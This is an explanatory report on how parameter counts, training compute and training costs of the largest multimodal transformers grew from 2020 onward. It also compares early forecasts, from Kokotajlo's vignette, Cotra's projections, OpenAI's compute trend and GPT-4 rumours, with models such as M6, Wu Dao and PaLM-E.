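# The size, training compute and training cost of the largest multimodal transformers: growth since 2020 and how forecasts of it fared

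## What does a parameter count measure, and how does it relate to compute and cost?

A transformer is a kind of neural network, introduced in 2017, that underlies almost all large AI models. A multimodal transformer takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text together with images, audio or video. Between 2018 and 2021 the largest transformers grew so fast that forecasters projected the trend years ahead. Such forecasts rely on the number of parameters in a model, the amount of arithmetic needed to train it, and the price of that arithmetic. These three quantities are less closely linked than one might expect, and a model's reported "size" can mean different things for different models.

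### Parameters and tokens

A parameter is one of the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, starting from random values. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The network looks up each token's list of numbers (an embedding) in a table and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from other tokens in the sequence into each token's list, and a feed-forward step then transforms each list separately. At the end, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. During training, the software compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

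Nearly all the parameters of a large model sit in its layers, so the shape of the network fixes the count. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave an approximation for the standard design:

parameters ≈ 12 × number of layers × width²

A standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Attention accounts for four of the twelve and the feed-forward step for the other eight. A hypothetical model with 100 layers and a width of 10,000 therefore has about 12 × 100 × 100 million = 120 billion parameters, and doubling its width would quadruple that. Kaplan and colleagues left the token lookup table out of their count because the trends were cleaner without it. Others include it, which is one reason published figures for the same model can differ by a percent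 or two.

A transformer's layers can process tokens that are not words. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut images into small square patches and multiplied the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix. This produced a list of numbers for each patch that a transformer could process as it does a word. With patches 16 pixels on a side, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens.

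*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, used in an open model built mainly at two Swiss universities. A separate program replaces each 16-by-16 block of pixels with one of 131,072 numbered codes, which join the pieces of words as tokens in the model's vocabulary. Sound is also converted into codes, at 40 a second, or 2,400 a minute. If video were treated as a series of pictures, at one 512-by-512 frame a second, a minute of it would come to 61,440 tokens, about 25 times as many as its soundtrack.

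Developers choose these rates. An older program from the same family as the one Xu and colleagues adopted uses blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so it produces four times as many tokens from the same picture. Two developers who each report ten trillion training tokens may therefore have trained on quite different amounts of material.

### Two ways to build a multimodal model

Most developers join a finished language model to a vision encoder, a smaller network already trained on pictures. They add a thin layer that converts the encoder's output into lists of the right length for the language model, then train the combined model further on images paired with text. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) describe building on a pretrained encoder as the usual practice in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* The alternative is to train a single network on mixed data from the first step, with no image-specific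 parts except the layer that turns patches into tokens. Researchers often call the joined design "late fusion" and the single-network design "early fusion" or "native".

Papers do not use the labels "early fusion" and "native" consistently. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) uses "early" to refer to when images enter the training data, and its early-fusion models keep a pretrained encoder. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese model, as native although it has a separate vision encoder. A model described as native may therefore contain more than one network.

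When a model joins an image encoder to a language model, its reported size may cover the language model alone or the whole model. The difference is small for the largest models. The encoders that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built had between 86 million and 632 million parameters, and the largest would add less than one percent to a language model of 70 billion parameters, but about a fifth to one of 3 billion.

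The design also affects how large the main network has to be, but the evidence on this conflicts. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models and found that the joined and single-network designs did about equally well for the same training compute, but that the joined ones needed more parameters. Chen and colleagues found the reverse on multimodal data, where the main network needed about 1.25 times as much arithmetic per token to reach the same result without an encoder. The most likely explanation is that Shukor and colleagues trained their encoders from scratch, while Chen and colleagues used a pretrained one. Both teams worked with models far smaller than the largest.

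### Dense models and mixtures of experts

A much bigger ambiguity in the parameter count arises with mixture-of-experts language models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, whereas dense models use all of them. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) explains that each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

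Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters that are used for every token, including all the attention parameters, and 16 experts with 5 billion parameters each, counted across all layers. It has a total of 10 + 16 × 5 = 90 billion parameters. If the router picks two experts for each token, 10 + 2 × 5 = 20 billion of them are active per token. Doubling the number of experts to 32 raises the total to 170 billion but leaves the active count at 20 billion.

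Training compute depends on active parameters, since a token requires arithmetic only in the parts of the network it passes through. All the parameters still have to be held in memory, because the next token may go to any of the experts. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights of the 90-billion-parameter model alone take up 180 gigabytes. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) describes this as a trade-off in which a model needs less training compute to reach a given quality but more memory.

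In a dense model, the total number of parameters equals the number used on each token, so a reported parameter count is unambiguous. In a mixture-of-experts model, the two counts can differ greatly. An and colleagues list two such models that Meta released in April 2025, Llama 4 Scout with 109 billion parameters and Llama 4 Maverick with 400 billion. Both use 17 billion parameters on each token, so they need about the same arithmetic per token even though Maverick is nearly four times the size of Scout.

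### From parameters to compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOPs, with a small s, is simply the plural. FLOPS with a capital S, or FLOP/s, usually stands for operations per second, a measure of speed.) For transformers there is a rule of thumb, which goes back to Kaplan and colleagues:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass through the network, each parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes two calculations for each layer: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The layer before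 it needs the second result for its own corrections. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, puts each calculation at roughly as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about four operations to the forward pass's two.

GPT-3, the text model that OpenAI published in 2020, makes a good worked case because it was dense and its developers disclosed both numbers. It had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

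6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations. This is slightly lower than an estimate based on the rounded count of 175 billion parameters because the paper uses the unrounded count of 174.6 billion.

Under this rule, halving the parameters and doubling the tokens leaves the compute C unchanged but changes the quality of the model. Researchers call the split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest prediction error for a given C compute-optimal.

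The 6ND estimate also omits the computation for interactions between tokens in the attention step, which grows with the length of the sequence, whatever the parameter count. Brown and colleagues ignored it because it is usually under a tenth of the total for models like theirs. For the invented 120-billion-parameter model above, the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues put this extra compute at less than 2 percent of 6ND with sequences of 2,000 tokens. At 120,000 tokens it would equal 6ND, doubling the total. About 117 pictures at 1,024 tokens each would fill a sequence of that length, so the omission is more serious for multimodal models than it was for GPT-3. Developers can limit the extra compute by keeping very long sequences for a separate, shorter stage of training, as Xu and colleagues did.

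When a multimodal model is built from pretrained parts, its compute total depends on whether the parts' earlier training is counted. Running a vision encoder during training also takes compute, which Shukor and colleagues count by adding a second term, six times the encoder's parameters times the image tokens that pass through it. The parts' earlier training usually takes far more. The larger Apertus model, which has 70 billion parameters, first trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, which by the rule took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and then on about 2 trillion tokens of text, images and audio, which took another 8.4 × 10²³. The second figure is the compute used to make the model multimodal, and the sum, which is more than eight times as large, is the compute used to produce the multimodal model as a whole. Epoch AI includes the compute of pretrained components in its database, as Epoch AI's *Estimation*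 explains.

### From compute to time and money

A chip's data sheet gives a peak speed in FLOP per second. Real training runs fall well short of it, because chips wait for data to arrive from memory or from other chips, and because the work never divides perfectly among thousands of them. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation, and Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical of large runs. The time a run takes is then

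time = C ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Training the hypothetical dense model with 120 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens requires C = 6 × 120 billion × 20 trillion = 1.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and utilisation is 40 percent, the chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The run then takes 3.6 million seconds, or 1,000 hours (about six weeks).

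The cost of renting the chips is

rental cost = chip-hours × hourly price

Running 10,000 chips for 1,000 hours uses 10 million chip-hours. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $20 million. If utilisation were 30 percent instead of 40 percent, the same run would take 1,333 hours and cost almost $27 million.

The length of the training run depends on the number of chips as well as the model's size. The run would take three weeks with 20,000 chips and a year with about 1,140, and would cost $20 million either way if utilisation and the hourly price per chip stayed the same. A forecast that a model will take a year to train is therefore partly a forecast of how many chips its developer will have and how long the developer will be willing to wait. The cost also depends on how many parameters are active for each token. If the model were a mixture of experts with 20 billion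 of its 120 billion parameters active, training it on the same tokens and chips would take a sixth of the compute and cost about $3.3 million.

Outsiders can also use the time formula in reverse to estimate compute when a developer reveals its hardware but not its parameters or tokens. OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, a version of ImageGPT, a transformer trained on pixels, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip. Epoch AI multiplies that time by the V100's peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 30 percent, and gets 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. It prefers to count operations where it can, because utilisation is often a guess. It expects estimates it labels "confident" to lie within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of about 31, each with 90 percent probability.

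Dollar figures also need care, because the rental formula covers one successful run and leaves out salaries, experiments and failed attempts. Many of the biggest developers own their chips, so analysts often use amortised cost for them instead, which is the part of the chips' purchase price that a run uses up.

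## How fast were models growing by 2022, and what did forecasters expect next?

In 2022 outsiders could still look up the parameter counts of most large models, or work them out from the developers' descriptions. For *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) gathered the counts of 238 notable machine-learning systems built since the 1950s. A system counted as notable if it had more than 1,000 citations, was widely recognized as historically important, set a record on a benchmark, or had an important use such as running a search engine. The dataset includes only the largest model from each paper. About 80 percent of the systems date from after 2010, so the data are thin for earlier decades.

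### One trend or two

Until 2018, model size grew by about 0.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, doubling roughly every 40 months. A single exponential curve fitted to the data from 2018 to 2022 rises by 0.9 orders of magnitude, or about eightfold, a year. Language models grew fastest, and vision models grew more moderately.

Growth in training compute sped up some years before growth in model size did. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that model size lagged until research shifted towards language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use. Game-playing systems have very few. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, took almost 100,000 times as much compute to train as the 2012 image classifier AlexNet, yet had fewer parameters.

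The single curve fits the years after 2018 poorly. On a chart, the models of those years fall into two groups, one below 20 billion parameters and one above 70 billion. Villalobos and colleagues therefore also fitted each group separately:

| Models | Number | Growth (orders of magnitude a year) | Interval | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.1 | 62% |
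| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.0 | 31% |
| 2018 to 2022, below 20 billion | 102 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 25% |
| 2018 to 2022, above 70 billion | 27 | −0.1 | −0.4 to 0.2 | 0% |

The smaller models roughly tripled in size each year. The largest ones did not grow, but there are only 27 of them, and the interval runs from shrinking by 60 percent a year to growing by almost 60 percent. The paper rounds the slope to zero, while the summary that Villalobos and colleagues published alongside it gives −0.1. A few early mixture-of-experts models from Google, with very high total parameter counts, pull the slope down. Without them, the line for large language models looks flat.

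Forecasts of the largest models depended heavily on which of these fits was used. Starting from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in 2020, three years of growth at the single curve's rate would give about 88 trillion parameters in 2023. The rate for the smaller models would give 5.5 trillion, and even the top of the interval for the largest models would give only 0.7 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues warned that their split fit might be overfitted, since they had divided a small sample by both date and size. Dividing by size also tends to flatten the slopes, because models above 20 billion parameters cannot raise the end of the lower trend and models below 70 billion cannot lower the start of the upper one. The flat line is therefore weak evidence that the largest models had stopped growing, but better evidence that much of the apparent eightfold annual growth came from a single jump, OpenAI's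 GPT-3.

### The gap between 20 and 70 billion parameters

Villalobos and colleagues call the empty stretch between the two groups the parameter gap, and credit Derek Jones with spotting it. To test whether chance could have produced it, they simulated 10,000 datasets with model sizes scattered randomly around a steady exponential trend and measured the widest gap in each. They estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000, but at 2 percent for the 71 language models alone and 23 percent for the mixed category that includes multimodal models. The gap was therefore mostly among language models, and the evidence for it there is much weaker than the 1 in 100,000 figure suggests.

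Some models did fall within the gap. The AI company Anthropic had a 52-billion-parameter model that did not meet the dataset's criteria, and Google had trained a 62-billion-parameter version of its language model PaLM. The gap also narrowed, from a full order of magnitude at first to about half an order of magnitude by early 2022.

One of the two explanations that Villalobos and colleagues favour is memory. During training, a chip has to store several other numbers for each parameter, so a single GPU (the type of chip that does most AI training) could hold only 1 or 2 billion parameters. A server with 8 or 16 GPUs could hold about 20 billion. To train a larger model, a developer had to spread it over several servers, which exchange data more slowly than chips within one server, and rewrite much of the training code. A developer who did that work would get more out of it by training a model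 much larger than 20 billion parameters than by training one slightly larger. The threshold is real, but the practitioners whom Villalobos and colleagues consulted did not name it as a major factor in their decisions.

Villalobos and colleagues find more support for the other explanation, competition with GPT-3. GPT-3 was ten times as large as any earlier language model, and anyone who wanted to beat it at generating text needed either a model of similar size or a new idea. Teams with other aims, such as generating Arabic or Japanese text or testing a new algorithm, had no reason to pay for so many parameters. This explanation does not easily explain why Word2Vec, an earlier system for representing words as lists of numbers, left no gap after its own tenfold jump in size. The researchers point out that GPT-3's jump, unlike Word2Vec's, raised the cost of training considerably.

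If competition explains the gap, the largest model grows when a rich developer decides to pay for a jump in size, and a smooth curve is poor at predicting when that will happen. Villalobos and colleagues also expected hardware to limit growth. Engineers could train a dense model of a trillion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, and Summit, then the fourth-fastest supercomputer in the world, had 27,648. Dense models beyond about 10 trillion parameters would probably need larger machines, links between supercomputers, or memory outside the GPUs.

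### The 2021 vignette

Almost a year before that paper, in August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, told a story of how AI would develop from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, wrote it for a workshop on such stories, or vignettes. He wrote the most realistic 2022 he could, took it as given, wrote 2023, and so on. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly. On the size and training of models, it runs as follows:

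- In 2022 OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have multimodal transformers of about GPT-3's size, trained on images, video and perhaps audio, and on better data.
- In 2023 the biggest have about half a trillion parameters. Training one takes a whole year, costs hundreds of millions of dollars and uses up "a significant fraction" of the output of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and other suppliers. Going much bigger looks hard.
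- In 2024 nothing substantially bigger appears. Companies spend their money on adapting the models they have. The largest training run so far has taken about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- In 2025 the models have "trillions of parameters", and developers have lost interest in making them bigger. They prefer to let models run for longer before answering.
- In 2026 bigger models train for longer, partly by playing games, and a new chip shortage begins.

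A footnote to the 2023 entry limits the half-trillion figure to dense parameters, so a mixture-of-experts model with a much higher total parameter count would not have contradicted it. Kokotajlo added the 2024 compute figure in an edit the day after he posted the story.

The entry for 2025 says the biggest models "already" have trillions of parameters, which fits poorly with the previous two entries, where they have half a trillion in 2023 and nothing substantially bigger appears in 2024. Kokotajlo may have meant total parameters for 2025, or imagined a burst of growth early that year. Cheaper training would have allowed such a burst, since by 2025 in the story a developer needs a tenth of the compute that the same model took in 2020, and each unit of compute costs a tenth as much. The jump would not have required a larger training run either. At GPT-3's low ratio of tokens to parameters,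 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to train a dense model of 2.2 trillion parameters.

Kokotajlo's forecast of half a trillion parameters in 2023, up from GPT-3's 175 billion in 2020, works out to growth of about 42 percent, or 0.15 orders of magnitude, a year. A reader objected in the comments that this implied a sharp slowdown, and cited a rumour that GPT-4, OpenAI's next large model, would have 32 trillion parameters. Kokotajlo confirmed that he expected dense models to grow more slowly than before. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, replied with a list that included dense models of about 10 trillion parameters, twenty times Kokotajlo's figure. Kokotajlo's growth rate is within the interval that Villalobos and colleagues later found for the largest models, while the rate implied by Hendrycks's figure is far outside it.

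### What half a trillion parameters would have cost

Kokotajlo gave a model size, training time and training cost for 2023, but no number of training tokens. The 6ND rule estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the compute implied by his forecast is proportional to the missing number.

GPT-3 was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, training a dense model with half a trillion parameters would take 860 billion tokens and 6 × 0.5 trillion × 0.86 trillion ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, which became a common yardstick in 2022, it would take 10 trillion tokens and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kokotajlo's figure of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about 17 trillion tokens, or 33 per parameter.

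The best guide to the time and price of each version is *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington that appeared a few months after the vignette. Lohn and Musser based some of their estimates on the A100, Nvidia's top AI chip at the time. They assumed that an A100 sustains 163 trillion FLOP per second, a speed engineers had measured while training large language models, and quoted a rental price of $2.939 an hour. At that speed and price, one A100 running for a year performs 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP and costs about $25,700.

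| Version of the 2023 model | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | A100s needed for one year | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 tokens per parameter, as for GPT-3 | 0.86 trillion | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 500 | $13 million |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 10 trillion | 3 × 10²⁵ | 5,800 | $150 million |
| Kokotajlo's compute figure | 17 trillion | 5 × 10²⁵ | 9,700 | $250 million |

A scaled-up GPT-3 would have cost at most a tenth of the forecast amount, and training it would have taken the forecast year only if the developer had used 500 chips. Developers already had far more. Two months after Kokotajlo posted his story, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, a dense language model with 530 billion parameters, which according to Lohn and Musser trained on 4,480 GPUs. That many A100s would have trained the scaled-up GPT-3 in about six weeks.

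The version with Kokotajlo's own compute figure fits best, at about $250 million for nearly 10,000 chips running for a year. The version with 20 tokens per parameter comes close, and moderately higher prices or lower utilisation would bring it to $200 million. Prices in 2023 were unknown in 2021, but an estimate based on GPT-3's training cost gives a similar result. A critic of the compute trend put that cost at $5 million to $12 million. Kokotajlo's figure is 159 times GPT-3's compute, which would cost $0.8 billion to $1.9 billion at the same price per FLOP. If prices fell tenfold in five years, as in the vignette, they would fall about fourfold by 2023, reducing the cost to $200 million to $480 million.

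So a year of training and a bill of hundreds of millions of dollars are consistent only if the model was trained on far more data per parameter than GPT-3 was. The extra data might have been images and video. Kokotajlo may also have worked backwards from a budget, since the compute figure came a day later and is about what $220 million would buy in 2023 at the prices in a forecast by Ajeya Cotra that he used.

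The chip share is harder to reconcile. Lohn and Musser estimated that 28 million Nvidia GPUs a year went to data centres, of which 10,000 would be about 0.04%. They warned that their estimate was probably too high, because it assumed that data-centre chips were as cheap as those in home computers.

Forecasters who agreed on the budget could still disagree widely about parameters, depending on how they expected developers to divide compute between parameters and data. Lohn and Musser defined "GPT-4" as a dense model with 17.5 trillion parameters, a hundred times as many as GPT-3. Using equations OpenAI had published in 2020, they estimated that it would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days of compute, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which 7,600 A100s could perform in a year for about $200 million. Their model was 35 times as large as Kokotajlo's for almost the same money, but it would have trained on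 only about 370 billion tokens, or one for every 47 parameters.

### "AI and Compute" and its critics

The best-known forecast of the period concerned compute rather than parameters. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the number of operations used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold in all. Moore's law, under which computing power doubles every two years, would have produced a sevenfold increase.

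The researchers saw reasons to think this could go on "for several more years". Start-ups were designing chips for AI, and programmers kept finding ways to use more chips at once. The hardware for the largest runs had cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. OpenAI also noted that companies used most of their neural-network compute for inference and could switch some of those chips to training. The researchers conceded that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit the efficiency of each, and that past trends could not show when.

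Objections soon followed. In July 2018, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) called the growth "astoundingly fast" and examined how long it could last. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* questioned whether the trend was good news for AI progress. Economists have taken the rising need for research effort in fields such as agriculture and chip manufacturing as a sign that new ideas are getting harder to find, and anyone who interprets AI's growing use of compute more optimistically should explain why AI is different.

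According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the compute of the largest known training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas the "AI and Compute" trend called for about ten doublings. To return to the trend, a developer would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

Lohn and Musser calculated what it would take for the largest training runs to stay on the trend in compute growth. By the end of 2021, the largest run should have used just over a million petaFLOPS-days, at a cost of more than $450 million. If the price of compute stayed constant, a single run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory, by October 2022. It would match the $13.25 billion cost of the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and exceed US GDP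 in June 2026. Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, which was faster than the recent rate, a run would still cost more than US GDP by May 2027.

The supply of chips would have fallen short even sooner. By the end of 2025, they estimated, one model would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If their figure for the number of chips were wrong by a factor of ten, that date would move by only a year. Their case that the trend could not continue is very strong, because it would hold even with large errors in nearly all its inputs.

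This argument counts only against a doubling time of 3.4 months, which means more than elevenfold growth a year. A much slower trend could continue for a long time before it reached the same limits. Lohn and Musser went further and expected only "more modest increases in compute", with progress coming mainly from better algorithms, better hardware and narrower applications. One reason they gave was the difficulty of coordinating thousands of chips. They also suggested that OpenAI had turned from building a bigger model to adapting GPT-3 for products such as Codex, which writes computer code. In Kokotajlo's story, the whole industry does much the same in 2024.

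GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days to train, compared with the 20,000 expected from OpenAI's trend, which put it about eight months behind. Epoch AI later concluded that OpenAI had overestimated the growth rate, and found evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it. Epoch AI estimated that training compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. That is a little over fourfold growth a year, close to the fivefold annual growth it reports for leading language models since 2020.

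### Cotra's projections

Kokotajlo took his approach to prices from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, she tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. To do this, she projected the compute of the largest training run over time from how much a developer would spend and how much compute a dollar would buy.

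Cotra guessed that the largest unpublished run of 2020 had cost $2 million to $8 million. She expected the largest run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, which would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at her forecast of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. This implied that spending would grow about threefold a year until 2025. According to Epoch AI's summary of her report, she expected growth to slow after that, with spending doubling every two years up to a ceiling of 1 percent of the GDP of the richest country. She expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years.

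She gave no separate figure for 2023, but a smooth path between her numbers for 2020 and 2025 puts the largest run of that year at roughly $80 million to $145 million. If the price of compute halved every two and a half years before 2025 too, that would buy 2 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Her figures can then stand beside Kokotajlo's and beside OpenAI's trend, continued from Lohn and Musser's figure for the end of 2021:

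| Forecast | Largest run by 2023 (FLOP) | Cost | Largest run by 2025 (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, at 2021 prices | 10²⁸ | $60 billion | 1.5 × 10³⁰ | $8 trillion |
| Cotra (2023 interpolated) | 2 to 3 × 10²⁵ | $80–145 million | 4 × 10²⁶ | $1 billion |
| Kokotajlo | 5 × 10²⁵ | hundreds of millions | no figure | no figure |

Cotra's and Kokotajlo's forecasts were similar for 2023 but differed after that. She projected that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, while in his story developers stopped scaling up in 2024. Kokotajlo wrote that he expected prices and algorithms to improve about 50 percent faster than she did in the near term, and companies to be willing to spend "a bit less". In his story, the improvement is somewhat more than 50 percent faster. From 2020 to 2025, training a given model becomes about 16 times cheaper at her rates and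 100 times cheaper at his.

Hadshar quotes Cotra as saying that, of all her quantitative estimates, the hardware price forecasts were "the most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had neither read the industry's own forecasts nor interviewed hardware experts. A later review discussed in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that Cotra had underestimated growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware.

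Professional forecasters were more cautious than Cotra. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, 80 of them "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Some questions were about the price of compute, training efficiency and how much a developer would spend on the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Rose Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model. The model gave a probability of about 46 percent that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050 when it used Cotra's best guesses, but only 35 percent by 2070 when it used the superforecasters' answers.

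### Rumours about GPT-4

The largest numbers in circulation came from rumours. *GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters* (2022), a blog's copy of a September 2021 article from the website Towards Data Science, gave a figure about three times the 32 trillion that Kokotajlo's reader mentioned. According to the headline, GPT-4 would be 500 times the size of GPT-3.

Numbers of this order were in the news at the time. In August 2021 the chip company Cerebras announced that a cluster of 192 of its machines could support models with up to 120 trillion parameters, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras CS-2 brain-scale chip can power AI models with 120 trillion parameters* (2021). Even with enough memory to hold a model of that size, a developer would still have to pay to train it.

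Lohn and Musser used OpenAI's 2020 equations again to estimate that training a 100-trillion-parameter model would take at least 83,000 A100s for a year and cost more than $2 billion. They thought a government could afford that. Interpolating between this estimate and the one for their 17.5-trillion-parameter model gives roughly $450 million for the rumoured 32 trillion parameters, and extending the same line downwards gives about $90 million for the 10 trillion parameters on Hendrycks's list.

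These estimates assume that enormous models are trained on very little data. Lohn and Musser's 100-trillion-parameter model would be trained on about 700 billion tokens, little more than twice as many as GPT-3. If its developer kept to GPT-3's ratio of tokens to parameters, compute would grow with the square of the model's size, and the training run would take about 10²⁹ FLOP. That would require 20 million A100s for a year and cost around $500 billion. At the same ratio, the 32-trillion-parameter model would cost about $50 billion. Fitting 100 trillion dense parameters into GPUs would also have been a problem. At 3,072 GPUs per trillion parameters, it would have taken about 300,000 GPUs, eleven times as many as Summit had.

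The rumour was not outlandish as an extrapolation, though. A single curve fitted to model sizes from 2018 to 2022 and extended from GPT-3 would have given 88 trillion parameters by 2023.

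## How large did multimodal transformers become between 2021 and 2023?

When Kokotajlo posted his story in August 2021, two multimodal transformers with more than a trillion parameters already existed, both in China. In May, *M6-T* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) had described a model with 1.003 trillion parameters that the e-commerce company Alibaba trained on pictures and captions. The other was a 1.75-trillion-parameter model from the Wu Dao project at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Tsinghua University dates to June. Jie Tang, a Tsinghua professor, led the project. In October, *M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reported a 10-trillion-parameter model from Alibaba.

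All three models were mixtures of experts, so a forecast about dense parameters did not cover them. No dense multimodal model passed half a trillion parameters until March 2023, when *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) presented a Google model with 562 billion.

| Date | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Data | How the developers built it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | M6-10B (Alibaba) | 10 billion | all | Chinese text, images | Trained on text, then on images with text |
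| March 2021 | M6-100B (Alibaba) | 100 billion | 0.3 to 0.5 billion | Chinese text, images | New transformer, finished image network |
| May 2021 | M6-T (Alibaba) | 1.003 trillion | 1.15 billion | Images with Chinese captions | New transformer, finished image network |
| June 2021 | Wu Dao 2.0 (Beijing Academy of AI) | 1.75 trillion | 5 to 8 billion | Text, images, video | Added experts to a dense 4.8-billion-parameter design |
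| October 2021 | M6-10T (Alibaba) | 10 trillion | uncertain | Chinese text, images | Trained one layer's parameters, then copied them to all layers |
| March 2023 | PaLM-E (Google) | 562 billion | all | Text, images, robot data | Joined a finished language model to a finished image model |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 1.8 trillion (leaked) | 280 billion (leaked) | Text, images | Added vision to a text model (leaked) |

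The active counts for the Chinese models are estimates from their published dimensions.

Most other well-known multimodal models of the period were dense and much smaller. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E had 12 billion parameters in January 2021, and CogView, a Chinese image generator, had 4 billion. In 2022 DeepMind's Gato, which played games and controlled a robot arm, had 1.2 billion. Google's PaLI, which answers questions about pictures, had 17 billion, and its image generator Parti had 20 billion. PaLI-X followed in 2023 with 55 billion. DeepMind's Flamingo came closest to 100 billion, with 80 billion. Most of Flamingo's parameters were in a language model that DeepMind had already trained.

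Most dense multimodal models stayed below 100 billion parameters. Chinese mixture-of-experts models passed a trillion, but used no more computation per token than a small dense model.

### Trillions of parameters on a few hundred chips

Alibaba's series began with *M6* (Lin, Men and colleagues, 2021). Researchers at Alibaba and Tsinghua collected 60.5 million images and 292 gigabytes of Chinese text, and trained two large models on them. M6-10B was dense, with 50 layers and a width of 4,096, which gives the reported 10 billion parameters by the rule of 12 × layers × width². M6-100B kept the 24 layers and the width of 1,024 of their small 327-million-parameter model, but replaced single feed-forward blocks with sets of 1,024 experts. It therefore had ten times the parameters of M6-10B but needed only about a twentieth of the arithmetic per token when each token was routed to two experts, or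 a thirtieth when it was routed to one.

M6-100B came close to M6-10B's prediction error (a log perplexity of 2.297 against 2.253, where lower is better) in about half the time, even though M6-10B had a head start from earlier training on text. But a twenty- or thirtyfold saving in arithmetic became only a two- or threefold saving in time. On 128 A100 chips, M6-100B processed 1,440 examples of 272 tokens a second, or about 3,060 tokens per chip. At six operations per active parameter, that comes to between 6 and 10 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, while Lohn and Musser assumed 163 trillion for dense language models. The main reason for the low rate is probably that the experts sit on different chips, so every layer has to send tokens across the network to their experts and back. Lin and colleagues found that this took up much of the time.

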